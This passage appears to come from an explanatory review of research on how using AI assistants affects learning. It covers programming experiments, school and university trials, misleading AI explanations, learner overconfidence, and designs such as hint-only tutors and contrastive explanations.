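| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
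| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the programmers without the assistant. So asking for explanations may protect learning. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The groups are also so small that one or two people could change an average a lot. To find out whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would have to tell a random half of the users to do it.

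Extra time or typing didn't seem to be enough for people to learn. Those who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, and those who kept asking the assistant to fix errors took the longest and scored lowest.

The harm may be smaller for people who need a skill for their work than it was in the study. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn Trio. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with newer tools, which can do more of a programmer's work without being asked at each step.

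### Trials in schools and universities

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested about a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practising mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam they took without it. Pupils with a tutor version, which gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better on the practice problems, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of pupils without AI.

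Suppose the pupils without AI averaged 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam. Those with the chatbot would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and those with the tutor version about 68 and 30. The tutor version seems to have prevented the drop in exam scores without teaching the pupils much more than they would have learned anyway. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought it was a great success.

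*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) reports that Kestin and colleagues (2025) had better results with a structured tutor. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, in which students using the tutor learned more in less time than those in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of just listening. It notes that the tutor made students complete the reasoning themselves, but that the test came straight after the lessons. The same article describes a two-year trial of another tutor that coached students instead of giving answers. This second tutor produced only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software.

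The broadest survey of this evidence is a Stanford review dated November 2026. Walker, Fesler and colleagues cover 52 studies that could test for cause and effect, 42 of them on AI tools for students. They conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently.

Some of the clearest harm occurs when people use AI to produce work. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025), 120 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation, some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot saved time, but Fan reports that its users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. This is one of the few experiments that tested people after more than a week or so.

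Rismanchian and colleagues found a similar pattern on a mathematics website used in American schools and colleges. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on practice problems they could paste into a chatbot as text than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their performance on the text problems also fell relative to the graph problems. The students didn't know they were part of a comparison, and the graph problems give a rough estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. But nobody recorded who was using a chatbot, so the evidence linking chatbot use to these changes is indirect.

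Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, using either AI or traditional resources. Those who had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and kept most of this advantage a week later. The students who mainly used AI to explain concepts gained most. Those who mainly used it to draft text wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it. As with the programmers, the students decided for themselves how to use the AI.

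These mixed results make it hard to say whether AI helps or harms learning in general. Most of the studies in the Stanford review are preprints that have not yet gone through peer review, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether the gains last.

### Why a ready answer can get in the way

People who explain material to themselves usually learn more than people who only study it, and someone who is given the answer has less reason to explain it. A pupil who has to solve an equation needs to ask why the next step is allowed, but if a chatbot has already solved it, she can copy the solution. This would explain the results with the Meal Assistant, the harm from the unrestricted chatbot in Turkey, and the low scores of programmers who had an AI assistant write everything.

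In a study of 199 American college students, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that those who got the correct answer and an explanation from an AI straight away did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The AI was giving feedback on the students' work, so they had presumably made an attempt already. People in the meal experiments also learned well from an explanation that followed their own answer. Hearing the answer may do little harm once someone has tried to find it and wants to know where they went wrong. That fits the earlier research, in which students often learned about as much from good explanations as from producing their own.

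Lack of practice could also explain much of the harm. A pupil who copies 20 solutions has solved fewer problems than one who works through them, and would probably do worse in the exam even if explaining made no difference. Fan points out that none of the experiments she reviews randomly assigned who did the thinking. Researchers assigned a tool, and people could read its hints passively or check its full solutions carefully. She therefore considers it a strong but unproven hypothesis that learning depends on who does the thinking.

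People who score low after losing access to an AI may not have learned less. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension in which people had an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it. They did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. People don't forget how to do arithmetic in 15 minutes, so some of them probably knew how to answer but didn't make the effort. For what appear to be the same experiments, Fan reports 1,222 participants and a drop of about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

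### Right answers with wrong explanations

An AI can give the right answer with a wrong explanation, and people may learn that explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some had no help, some had only the AI's advice, and others had the advice with either correct explanations or incorrect ones.

Incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying architectural styles on their own afterwards, even when the AI's advice had been correct. They also impaired people's reasoning about the styles and made their decisions less accurate while the AI was still helping. Hypothetically, an AI might correctly call a cathedral Gothic but cite round arches as the sign of a Gothic building. Someone who believed this would identify that cathedral correctly but misjudge the next one she saw by herself.

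Wrong explanations seemed to do no harm in the experiments by Chi and colleagues, but those students had a correct text to check them against. People learning from an AI may have nothing to check its explanation against, and if they find out that its answer was right, they will probably trust the explanation more. A design that gives people only an explanation, like the most successful version of the Meal Assistant, could be especially risky because they have to base their whole answer on that explanation.

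Checking an AI's accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem. The AI in the Gothic example would score perfectly while teaching its users a false rule.

### Confidence after using a chatbot

People who learn from a chatbot may also overestimate what they have learned. Researchers at the University of Chile compared students who discussed some topics with ChatGPT to students who read texts containing the same information. According to the newspaper El Día, the ChatGPT users were more confident but gave worse answers. Two specialists scored the ChatGPT users' answers at an average of 2.47 out of 4, compared with 2.75 for the readers' answers. The newspaper links this to the illusion of explanatory depth, since a fluent explanation can make people feel they have mastered a subject.

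The readers also wrote longer answers (59.6 words on average, compared with 43.8) and kept closer to the original wording, so some of their advantage may have come from remembering phrases rather than understanding the topic. El Día doesn't report how many students took part or how the researchers divided them into groups, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

The business magazine Inc. Russia reported on a study of 88 students at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. The researchers divided learning into understanding a concept, solving problems and checking the results, and randomly gave students GPT-4o at different stages. Students who had it while solving problems did better on the final test than those who had it only while studying the concept. The researchers think its hints and summaries reduced the mental effort of solving the problems, which runs against the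 idea that learners should struggle through them alone.

Only the students in the problem-solving group who depended heavily on the AI were overconfident. They scored lower on the test than the other participants but rated their own knowledge higher. The study had 88 participants, so this group must have been small. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to depend on the AI, so students who overestimate themselves might just be more willing to accept an answer without checking it.

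The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were not overconfident in this way. Those without the assistant correctly said they had learned more, and some of those with it admitted to feeling "lazy" or having gaps in their understanding. But they rated their learning after taking the quiz, and may have realized how little they knew while attempting it, as people do when they try to explain how a zipper works. If so, a short test without the AI could be an easy way to correct the overconfidence, although none of these studies tested that.

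Enjoyment is also a poor guide to how much students learn. Walker and colleagues describe several studies in which students preferred working with AI, or found it less tiring, but learned no more than others.

### Designing for accuracy and learning

The explanation-only version of the Meal Assistant improved people's answers and taught them something. Doing both has been harder with other designs. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats accuracy and learning as separate goals, and uses records of earlier decisions to train a program to choose which kind of help to give and when. The program consistently made people's decisions more accurate when accuracy was the goal, but improved learning only in some cases. An AI can raise accuracy just by giving people the right answer, but it has no equally simple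 way to make them learn.

A different approach is to explain the AI's answer by contrasting it with the mistake a person is likely to make. If many people assume that salads are low in fat, the explanation could say that this one has more fat than the sandwich because it contains a whole avocado. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested this idea by comparing people's answers before and after the AI's help. The improvement claimed in its title is plausible, since a similar contrast helped students learn about the circulatory system.

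The AI can also coach while the person does the task. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had people practise responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. Fan reports that the 968 participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. But coaching has to be specific enough to act on. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) found that students who got direct advice were much more likely to revise their work than those who got only prompts to reflect on it. Combining the two worked best.

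Some designs are meant to stop people from relying too much on AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics program for American middle-school pupils. The tutor improved scores on practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and it had no clear overall benefit on a later test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) made help with logic puzzles either cheap or expensive. People's scores without AI rose by 1.95 if they had never had help, by 1.66 if help was expensive and by 1.32 if it was cheap. We would expect this order if easy help reduces learning, but even the largest difference could be due to chance.

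Outcome feedback might also help, because people would find out which of the AI's explanations had misled them. Berger and colleagues studied decisions people made with an AI, so their evidence doesn't show whether feedback would help people once they no longer had the AI.

All these designs require people to learn while they work, which may be a bad idea when the work is urgent, such as when a doctor needs an answer at once. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people could learn alongside an AI's work instead of having to do part of it. A hospital could, for instance, let the AI advise on urgent scans and have trainees diagnose the same scans later, before seeing its advice. Zhu and colleagues have examined their proposal only in hypothetical cases, so nobody knows yet whether busy people would do the extra practice.
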